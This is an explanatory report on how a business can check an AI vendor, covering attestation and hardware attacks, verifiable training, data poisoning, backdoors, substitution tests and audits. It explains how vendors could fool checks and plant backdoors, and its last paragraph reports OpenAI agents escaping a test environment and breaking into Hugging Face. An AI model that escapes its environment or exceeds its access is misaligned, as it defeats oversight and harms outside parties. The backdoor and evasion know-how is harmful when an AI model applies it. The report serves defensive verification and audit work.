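SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program. The test equipment maker Keysight (2025) reported that two physical attacks on SGX, Battering RAM and WireTap, defeated attestation as well as secrecy. Intel (2025) replied that the attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms and that it regards physical attacks of this type as out of scope.

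The TEE.fail attack showed that newer memory is vulnerable too. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an Intel attestation report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest trust level. SC Media reported that stolen signing keys could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, although the attack was on the main processor.

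The more recent attacks need less equipment or none. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device installed in minutes and does the rest in software. On Intel TDX, it let a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that earlier attacks on DDR5 could only observe the memory, whereas this one could change what the processor read.

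Mior doesn't need an interposer, and an AI server already contains GPUs. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers testing Mior on one recent AMD processor read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation report describe harmless software. AMD listed fixes dated 12 August for both attacks and planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior.

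All six attacks assume that the attacker has physical access to the server or controls its most privileged software, so attestation still protects well against another customer or an employee with ordinary access. It protects the insurer least against the company that owns the machines, since a cloud company can easily afford $159. Such a company is held back by its own security staff and by the damage to its business if customers found out. Governments are also a threat, as De Meulemeester and colleagues list legally compelled access among the ways to reach a server. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

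The insurer can reduce the risk by having an independent cloud company run the TEE, so the vendor has no physical access to it. The insurer can also reject reports from processors with outdated firmware, and accept reports only from processors that the cloud company has registered as being in its data centres. The registration check would stop someone from using a signing key stolen from a machine elsewhere. Meta added a similar control after the WhatsApp audit.

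### Attesting a model and its data

An ordinary report covers the software that started, but a buyer may also want to know which dataset and model that software used. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds this information to the signed report. The system hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation, such as fine-tuning or a test, and the processor signs those hashes along with the software's measurement. The buyer can check the hashes without seeing a confidential dataset or the weights.

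Large datasets make this difficult. They may not fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, in random order, while someone outside the TEE could be changing them. PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order of reading, so the system turns each record d and its position i into a large number h(d, i) and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime q:

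dataset hash = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the program can read the records in random order without changing the result. Including each record's position means the result changes if someone swaps two records on the disk. A record read three times enters the product three times, so a vendor that skipped a promised pass over the data would get a different result.

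The researchers tested their system on an Intel TDX machine with one H100. The times below compare work in the TEE with and without the extra measurements, for data read from disk. They don't include the time added by the TEE itself.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Training a small model with 124 million weights | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
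| Running a standard knowledge test on the 8-billion-weight model | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Answering 50 prompts in one session | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Answering a single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Calculating statistics about a large text collection | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations, though their detailed results reach 11.4%. Their percentages are lower than those in the table because they divide the extra time by the total time rather than by the original time.

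Most of the extra time for a single prompt is spent hashing the model, which takes about 27 seconds for 15 gigabytes of weights. At that speed, a 140-gigabyte model would take a little over four minutes, so the insurer would want one proof for a day's letters instead of one for each letter. Hashing the training records adds little time for a dataset as small as the insurer's. At about 2.4 milliseconds per record, three passes over 20,000 letters would add less than two and a half minutes.

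With this system, the insurer could check that the vendor had trained its adapter on exactly those letters, starting from an agreed base model. The proof doesn't show that the base model was sound, or that the vendor didn't train something else on another copy of the letters. The researchers assume the chips are trustworthy, exclude physical attacks and leave training across many machines to future work. The vendor has to use the system during training. If it didn't, replaying pieces of the earlier run in a TEE may recover some of the missing evidence.

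### Matching the audited model to the one that answers

The same hashes can connect an audit to the live service. When an auditor tests a model with PAL\*M, the signed report includes hashes of the weights, the test questions and the score. When the model later answers one of the insurer's letters, another report includes hashes of the weights, the letter and the answer. If the two hashes of the weights match, the model that answered the letter is the one the auditor tested. Because the evaluation runs inside a TEE, the insurer also doesn't have to take the score on trust.

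The match must cover everything that affects the answer. For the insurer, that means the base model, the adapter, and any standing instructions and filters. If the reports cover only the base model, the vendor could replace the adapter without the insurer noticing.

Separate hashes for the weights and the surrounding software make updates easier to manage. When the vendor patches a security flaw in the program that runs the model, the software's hash changes but the weights' hash doesn't, so the insurer can approve the patch without paying for another full audit of the model.

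### Testing for substitution without attestation

A buyer without attestation can look for signs that the vendor has switched models. The insurer's weekly accuracy check may miss a switch, because a cheaper model can score almost as well as the original. Comparing individual answers is more informative, since two models that are both 95% accurate will usually make different mistakes.

Even an unchanged model may answer a few of the 1,000 weekly letters differently, because the way a provider groups requests can cause small rounding differences that change a close decision. The insurer should expect about five changes if this affects 0.5% of letters, and about 40 if a substitute model disagrees with the original on 4% of them. An alarm set at 13 changes would go off falsely in about 0.2% of weeks and would almost certainly catch a complete substitution.

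A partial substitution is much harder to catch. If the vendor sends only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the expected number of changes rises from 5 to 8.5, and the same alarm goes off only about 9% of the time. If the insurer tested 10,000 letters and set the alarm at 72 changes, it would catch the substitution about 93% of the time, but it would have to pay for ten times as many requests.

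If the API returns the probabilities the model gives each token, comparing them would reveal smaller differences with fewer letters. The comparison would also pick up harmless changes, such as a move to different hardware, so the insurer would need to ask for an explanation before alleging a breach.

A vendor can defeat these tests if it recognises them. It could send the 1,000 test letters to the original model, or return stored answers to them, while a cheaper model handles everything else. The insurer can make this harder by mixing the test letters into its normal traffic and choosing different ones each time from a larger set.

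The tests also depend on reliable answers to compare against. When a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, the insurer can run the same weights on a rented machine and produce those answers itself. With a closed model, the insurer has only the answers it collected when the service began. If the vendor was already using the wrong model by then, later answers will match the collected ones and the insurer won't notice the error.

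## Obtaining evidence of how the model was trained

Matching hashes can show that the model in service is the one an auditor tested, but not how the vendor made it. To establish how it was made, the insurer needs evidence that the vendor produced the weights from the agreed starting model, letters and procedure, and did nothing else to them.

Training suits this kind of checking because it is a long series of small steps, each of which has the same form:

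new weights = f(current weights, batch of letters, settings)

If the parties have agreed on f and the settings, anyone with the same inputs can repeat a step and compare the results. The insurer's adapter takes 3,750 steps to train, with 20,000 letters, three passes and 16 letters per batch. If the vendor cheated, at least one step in its account must use the wrong inputs or report weights that those inputs don't produce. The main methods differ in who looks for that step and what they can see.

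| Method | Extra computing | Who sees the letters and weights | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | As much as the original run | Whoever repeats it | That someone repeating it is honest |
| Recording the run and spot-checking it | About 13% to 21% for recording in one system, plus the checks | The vendor, if the checks run in a TEE | The TEE, and enough checks |
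| Attested training | Small if the model fits on GPUs with TEEs | Only the approved program | The chip makers and whoever houses the machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times the original work for an adapter | The vendor | Cryptography |

### Repeating the run

Repeating the insurer's run would need little computing. At the speed Jin and colleagues measured for training an adapter on a model with 8 billion weights, three passes over 20,000 letters would take about 22 minutes on one GPU. The difficulty is getting access to both the letters and the base model. The insurer could repeat the run alone with an open-weight model, but the vendor of a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to another company.

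*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes a way to settle disputes between a vendor and an auditor who repeats the training run. Both keep hashes of the weights during training. If their final hashes differ, they compare earlier ones to find the first step where they disagree, halving the range of possible steps each time. Twelve comparisons are enough for 3,750 steps, and a judge then has to rerun only the disputed step. A vendor that refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

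A buyer without a trusted auditor can compare training results from several cloud companies. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides a training run into short stretches, sends some of them to more than one company, and looks for results that differ from the rest. In a test where half the companies each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It can work with as few as three companies, but it assumes that some are honest and that the dishonest ones don't collude. It would also expose the insurer's letters to three companies instead of one.

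### Why honest runs differ

Repeating a training run faithfully on a different machine usually produces slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds that to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different types of GPU split them differently. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so the differences can grow.

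Even a tiny difference changes a hash completely, so honest vendors would fail an exact comparison. Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches on three kinds of Nvidia GPU by calculating with extra digits, rounding the results, and having the trainer record which way it rounded the close cases. Their largest model had only 117 million weights.

Most newer systems accept results that fall within a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, the system will reject honest vendors' work, and if it is too loose, it will leave room for tampering. *OVIG* ran the same training on ten kinds of GPU, compared the gradients (the calculated direction and size of the change to each weight), and set the tolerance at three times the largest differences. When a tolerance was reused on a different dataset, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches of training. For most other changes of set-up,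 the rate was 0.1% or less.

If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly failing an honest vendor, that vendor would fail at least one of 300 independent checks about 26% of the time. The contract should therefore call for repeating a failed check on other hardware before anyone alleges a breach.

*OVIG* adds only 14.3% to the computation needed for training. However, it requires the starting model and the dataset to be public so that a committee can replay parts of the run, which rules it out for the insurer's letters.

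### AFTUNE, step by step

AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, allows spot checks without showing the buyer the vendor's weights. A large model is a stack of layers. In each training step, results pass up through the layers and gradients pass back down. AFTUNE treats the run as a grid of layers and training steps and divides it into blocks, typically of four layers and eight steps each.

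1. The vendor publishes a hash of its base model before it signs any contract. The insurer hashes its own letters and their correct categories.
2. During training, the vendor saves the numbers that cross the edges of each block. These are the results and gradients that pass between groups of layers, and the weights at the start and end of each group of steps. It sends the hashes to the insurer.
3. When training is over, the insurer picks blocks at random.
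4. A TEE on the vendor's side loads the saved inputs for each chosen block, checks them against the hashes and redoes the calculation.
5. The TEE reports whether its results match the recorded ones within the tolerance. The weights stay with the vendor.

The vendor calculates these hashes itself, so it could submit hashes of false numbers. But each block's output is the next block's input, so if the vendor falsifies one block's output, the next block must either start from the false numbers or fail to match. The chain begins with the published base model and the insurer's own letters, so a false account must contain at least one bad block. The vendor can choose where to put it, but must do so before it knows which blocks the insurer will check. If the insurer starts checking during training, the vendor may learn which blocks the insurer tends to pick.

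Recording added 16% to the training time for an adapter on an 8-billion-weight model. The insurer's run would take about 26 minutes instead of 22, if its letters are about as long as the test examples. The vendor would also have to store roughly 3 terabytes of records.

The checks take longer than the training because the TEE runs on an ordinary processor. Checking a block takes up to 48 seconds, including the time to rebuild any weights that the vendor didn't save. The insurer's run would have about 3,750 blocks, so checking 300 of them would take about four hours on one machine. Checking every block would take about 50 hours, or five hours on ten machines. For a job this small, the insurer may as well pay for a full check.

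AFTUNE can also check individual answers once the model is in service. On two language models, recording slowed answers by 4% to 15%, and checking one group of layers took 6 to 27 seconds. Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for these checks, because rounding errors in a common 16-bit format were often as large as the changes an attacker would need to make to alter an answer.

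### How much spot checks catch

If a fraction p of the blocks is bad and the insurer checks n blocks at random from a very large number, its chance of finding at least one bad block is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of blocks tampered with | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

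Spot checks work well against a vendor that wants to save money, because it would have to skip work in many blocks to save much. Jin and colleagues calculated that, in a short run, checking 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of catching a vendor that skipped a quarter of the steps.

These checks work much less well against sabotage. An attacker who changes a tenth of the weights in a single step may affect only one block, so checking half the blocks would catch the change only half the time. If the insurer's run had one bad block, 300 checks would have about an 8% chance of finding it.

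The buyer is more likely to catch a particular attack if it checks the blocks where that attack would show up. Poisoned examples enter through the lowest layers, which read the letters. Jin and colleagues calculate that the 1,401 poisoned examples used in an earlier attack would affect at least 22 of the blocks that read the data. Checking a tenth of these blocks would catch the attack about 90% of the time. The insurer's run has only about 470 such blocks, so the insurer could check them all in a little over six hours.

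### Training Witnesses

AFTUNE covers fine-tuning from a base model that the buyer has to take as given. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a recording system that can also cover training from scratch. A program on the trainer's machines writes a record for every update to the weights. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, of the batch of data, and of the optimizer state (the running totals that the training method carries from one step to the next).

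Each record includes a hash of the previous one, and the program signs it with a key that it uses only once. Changing an old record would break the chain. After the program records an update, a random draw determines whether it must replay that update. The trainer can't predict the draw, so it can't cheat only on updates that won't be replayed. An abandoned run counts as a failure, because otherwise the trainer could keep starting again until none of the updates it cheated on were selected for replay.

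Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each grid of weights by a fixed, much narrower grid and hashes the small result. Changing only a few weights will almost certainly change that result. A cheat has to alter many weights at once to keep it the same, which makes a replay more likely to expose the change. Liu and Sharma also tried to train a 100-million-weight model on something new without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every altered version they reported.

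The records can also help show whether a particular text was in the training data. The program stores a hash of every run of tokens of a fixed length, so a checker can hash a letter the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the text was included. If the records account for every update, the absence of a match shows that the text was left out. That result would give the insurer much stronger evidence than canaries could that the vendor had kept its letters out of the next base model. But the hashes match only exact wording, so a vendor that rephrased the letters before training on them would pass the check.

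The checker also needs access to the model and the training data for the system to show both what was included in training and what was excluded. If the checker has only the weights, the system protects against undeclared additions but not against a false claim that something was left out. An insurer that rents a closed model would have to send an auditor.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of updates replayed, training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system caught nearly all attacks that were large enough to poison a model. An older method, which looks for signs that the model has memorised its recent data, couldn't reliably detect added data.

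Those tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a trainer slipped in 250 poisoned documents, one per update, replaying 1% of updates would catch the tampering about 92% of the time. If the trainer packed the same documents into 16 updates, the same check would catch it only 15% of the time, though the poisoning might then work less well.

The system's main weakness is the recording program, which runs on machines the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume the trainer can't extract, alter or imitate it. This assumption is reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, which is one of their intended uses. A vendor with a lot of money at stake would have more time and reason to reverse-engineer the program. Their design also allows for a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, though this would be slower. A buyer could ask the vendor to run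 the program in a TEE, which would probably be safer than relying on disguised code.

### Attested training and zero-knowledge proofs

If the whole training run takes place inside a TEE, spot checks are unnecessary. The reported slowdown varies widely. Jin and colleagues trained a small image model in a TEE on an ordinary processor, and it took 31 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. PAL\*M's extra measurements barely slowed fine-tuning on a GPU with its own TEE. When the base model fits on such a GPU, attested training is probably the insurer's best option, especially if an independent cloud company runs the machines. The vendor has to agree to it before training starts.

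A zero-knowledge proof is a short file showing that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers that went into it. It doesn't require trust in a chip maker. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing proofs of training cover the whole process, starting from the data and a random seed. These proofs hide the data and the weights, but not the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method is often a trade secret.

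Producing the proof takes a lot of time and GPU memory, because the program has to convert the model's arithmetic into a form that GPUs process inefficiently and account for every intermediate result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the system in *VeriLoRA* (2025) takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of adapter training on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

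At those rates, proving the insurer's 3,750 steps would take between 5 and 11 days on one GPU, or roughly $400 to $800 at $3 an hour. The real cost depends on how much text each step covers and could be several times higher, but a buyer with a small adapter and a serious reason to distrust the vendor could still afford it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and produces a final proof that a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. According to Xia and colleagues, the paper doesn't report the size of the model.

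Training that changes all of a model's weights is much harder to prove. A table in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier system that needed 882 seconds per step for a network with only 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by having the vendor prove how well its finished model predicts test texts, which an auditor chooses after the vendor has committed to the weights. They estimate that the main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The method stops the vendor from tuning the model to the test or swapping in another one, but it doesn't show how the vendor trained the model.

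### Agreeing on the random seed

Training programs use random numbers to shuffle the data and to set an adapter's starting weights. A single number, called the seed, determines all of these random numbers, so anyone replaying the run needs the same seed.

A vendor that chooses the seed can influence the model without breaking any rule. It could train the insurer's adapter with 1,000 different seeds, keep the version that best serves its purposes, and submit honest records for that run. At 22 minutes per run and $3 an hour, this would cost about $1,100. Jia and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an attacker can plant a backdoor just by changing the order of the training data. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide some backdoors from any examination of the weights, which makes control of the seed more important.

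Recording the seed doesn't help if the vendor has already tried other seeds. It is better for the insurer and the vendor to choose the seed together, after they have fixed the base model, the letters and the settings. If the insurer chose it alone, its regulator and customers would have to trust the insurer, and the vendor might worry that the insurer had picked a seed to make the training go badly. Each side picks a long random number and sends the other its hash. When both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers and combine them to calculate the seed. As long as one side picked at random, neither can steer the result. The contract should count it as a failure if the vendor refuses to reveal its number or abandons the run. Otherwise the vendor could keep trying until it got a seed it liked.

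### Faithful training on bad data

All these methods can show that the vendor followed the procedure, but following it with bad data still produces a bad model. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about web data in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A secure system can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

In 2025, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in models with only 250 malicious documents. Larger models needed about as many as smaller ones, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. If such documents are in the agreed dataset, every training step will still replay correctly. The insurer's letters come from the public, so a fraudster could in principle send in poisoned ones, although the insurer's own staff decide which category each letter belongs in.

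Inspecting the data may not be enough either. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained another copy of the same base model on the lists, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The lists didn't mention owls, and filtering them didn't remove the effect. The trait generally didn't carry over when the two models had different base models.

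This matters if the vendor adds artificial letters to the insurer's 20,000. If another version of the same base model wrote the added letters, they could pass on a trait that nobody would find by reading them. The insurer can ban such additions, or require the vendor to record which model wrote each one and how the vendor had trained that model.

### The base model

Evidence about fine-tuning takes the base model as its starting point, so it can't show whether that model was sound. In AFTUNE, the insurer accepts the base model hash that the vendor published. The vendor published the hash before signing the contract, so it couldn't have prepared a special base model for the insurer, but the version it gives everyone could still contain a backdoor. Even if the vendor honestly trains the model on the insurer's letters for three passes, that backdoor might remain intact.

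A vendor could record the base model's training too. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that even the largest training runs could be proved, but Liu and Sharma describe that work as a formal sketch that needs dedicated hardware. Liu and Sharma's own system is much closer to practical use, but they tested it only on models with up to 2 billion weights, and leading models are far larger.

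The vendor also has to keep the records during training. If a base model was trained without them, the only direct check is to repeat the whole training run, which no insurer could afford even if the vendor handed over the data. A buyer that wants this evidence should ask for it when choosing a base model, and may have to accept a smaller or less capable model to get it.

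## Auditing the vendor

Someone has to inspect the vendor's records and systems and talk to its staff to find out whether a former employee still has a password to the vendor's storage, or whether anyone follows the deletion procedure. Replaying a training run can't show either. Few vendors let every customer inspect them this way. Vendors usually pay for one inspection and send all their customers the same document, so the insurer first has to work out what the document covers.

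### Reports, certificates and bespoke audits

The most common document is a SOC 2 report. The vendor chooses which of its systems to include and lists its own controls, such as "a manager approves each new access right". A licensed accounting firm judges whether those controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, then signs the report. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

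In a type I report, the accountants give an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. For a type II report, they also sample records to test whether the controls worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months. A vendor could write a good access procedure the week before a type I inspection and never use it, so the insurer should ask for type II.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how they assess risks. A certification body interviews staff, samples records and issues a certificate that lasts three years, with follow-up audits at least once a year. A certified vendor can still sell a bad model, because the certificate covers the management process, not the product.

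In a bespoke audit, the parties agree on the questions the auditor will answer. Of these inspections, only a bespoke audit is likely to check whether the vendor trained the insurer's adapter as agreed, and the insurer needs a contractual right to one.

| | Who sets the scope | What the auditor examines | Period | What the opinion leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 type I | Vendor | Design of the listed controls | One date | Whether anyone used the controls |
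| SOC 2 type II | Vendor | Design, plus samples of records | Usually 3 to 12 months | Other systems, and anything after the period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Vendor, subject to the certification body's review | Management procedures, with sampled records and interviews | Three years, with yearly visits | Whether a particular model is accurate or safe |
| Bespoke audit | The parties, by contract | Whatever the contract allows, such as training logs | As agreed | Anything the parties excluded or the vendor withheld |

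### How to read a report

Suppose the vendor sends the insurer a SOC 2 type II report in November. The accountants' opinion is "unqualified", meaning they found no problem serious enough to change their overall conclusion, but the insurer still needs to read the rest of the report.

The insurer should start with the description of the system. If this covers the vendor's API but not its tuning service, the accountants did not examine the service that received the 20,000 letters. The description also names any suppliers that the vendor has "carved out" of the report, often including the cloud company, and the insurer needs separate reports for those. If the vendor left out the confidentiality category, the accountants may not have tested how it deletes customers' data. Because the vendor lists its own controls, the report may not cover training on customers' data.

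The exceptions, which are the tests that failed, come next. The accountants might have checked 25 people who left the company and found that three could still open customer storage a month later. If 200 people left that year, the best estimate is that 24 kept their access, but the sample is so small that the true number could be from about 5 to 60. A sample can also miss a problem completely. If 20 of 400 access rights had no approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all 20 about 27% of the time.

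Finally, the insurer should check what period the report covers. If that period ended in March and the vendor moved its training to new machines in June, the report doesn't cover the new machines. Vendors often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked that letter.

An ISO certificate is usually only a page or two long, so the insurer should also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor explains which of the standard's controls it uses. The insurer should also check the certificate's scope, because a certificate for a vendor's use of AI in its own customer service doesn't cover the models it trains for others.

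### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower called DeepDelver released leaked reports and accused the company of hosting web pages that listed security measures its clients had never put in place. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower also alleged that audit conclusions were written before the observation periods ended, and that reports rated controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident tests.

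Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It wrote that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It described the "pre-filled" board minutes and policies as templates for customers to finish, and said that reports resemble one another when many companies use the same set of controls.

Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a hostile and unverified account, says 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, with the same typo in each. A shared template could explain that, but not a conclusion written before the audit period had ended, if that happened. Oliver, who had not verified the allegations either, wrote in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that they were specific enough to take seriously, and blamed the industry for turning SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise.

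Delve's own account is enough to make a buyer careful. Delve says that its platform gives auditors the evidence and gives customers a draft report to edit, and that customers can choose an auditor from its network. An auditor that depends on one company for clients has a reason not to disappoint it. The insurer can look up the accounting firm's licence, confirm directly with the firm that it signed the report, and compare the date of the opinion with the end of the period it covers. It can also ask the vendor for a piece of the underlying evidence, such as the last quarterly access review, which a vendor that carried out the review should be able to find quickly.

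### Four levels of assurance

Even a sound SOC 2 report contains little about how a vendor develops AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company tells it. The costs below are the paper's loose estimates, and the dates are from January 2026.

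| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
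| AAL-3 | Several years | Full white-box access, training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

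The dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the time.

They also warn about "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A developer has many models at once, and versions tuned for particular customers may have different safeguards from the main product. An auditor could correctly find that the vendor's flagship model is well controlled without examining anything connected with the insurer's adapter. It could also correctly find that the public API is secure when the storage for weights is not.

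Access has improved since January. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from the inside. One of them, the AI safety group Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI has promised access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

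That access is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But each team looks at a few agreed areas, so the pilot as a whole probably falls short of an AAL-2 audit of the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many researchers were disappointed because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access.

### How much access an auditor needs

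Vendors resist giving auditors deep access, so it helps to know what auditors would gain from it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes. They varied the probe's depth of access to a model, its number of queries and its size, and ran each combination 64 times.

In one task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An insurer that wants to know whether its model labels letters from one region as complaints too often should send more test letters before it argues about access to internals.

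Access mattered much more when the probe had to detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final prediction had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Averaged over the other settings, the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

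The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 example conversations but no view of the model's layers, the average AUC was 0.90. With 100 examples and one layer it was 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and one layer it was 0.98. Using more layers barely raised the average. A vendor that refuses full white-box access might agree to show one layer, and for this task the auditor would lose little.

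The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. More access or data sometimes made this worse. The probes also learned from labelled examples that a real auditor may not have, and two of the three tasks used tiny models. For a buyer, the study is mainly a reason to negotiate over queries, computing and access together. It doesn't cover logs, internal documents or interviews, which an audit of the vendor's organisation depends on most.

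### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Vendors usually choose and pay their own auditors, and this has gone badly in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard to show the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to show the danger of letting a manufacturer certify its own work. They support banning fees that depend on the audit's result but don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still want next year's contract. In other fields, auditors treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor with $3 million in annual fees would reach 15% with a single $450,000 contract, and there are few leading developers to work for.

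*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them and that keep full editorial control. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, may not meet these conditions. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

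An evaluator with no such ties can still have weak control over what it publishes. The research organisation METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about the evaluation. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything. METR deserves credit for disclosing the condition, and a buyer should be more worried by a report in which the auditor doesn't describe its terms at all.

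The insurer can't afford to commission an AAL-1 audit for a small adapter, but 30 customers sharing a $450,000 audit would pay $15,000 each. They could choose the auditor together, and the vendor could still object to a firm that works for a competitor. If that isn't possible, the insurer can pay for a much narrower audit of its own training job, or at least ask how much of the auditor's income comes from the vendor.

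### Access, timing and the report

Even a good auditor may find little if the audit's scope is narrow. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

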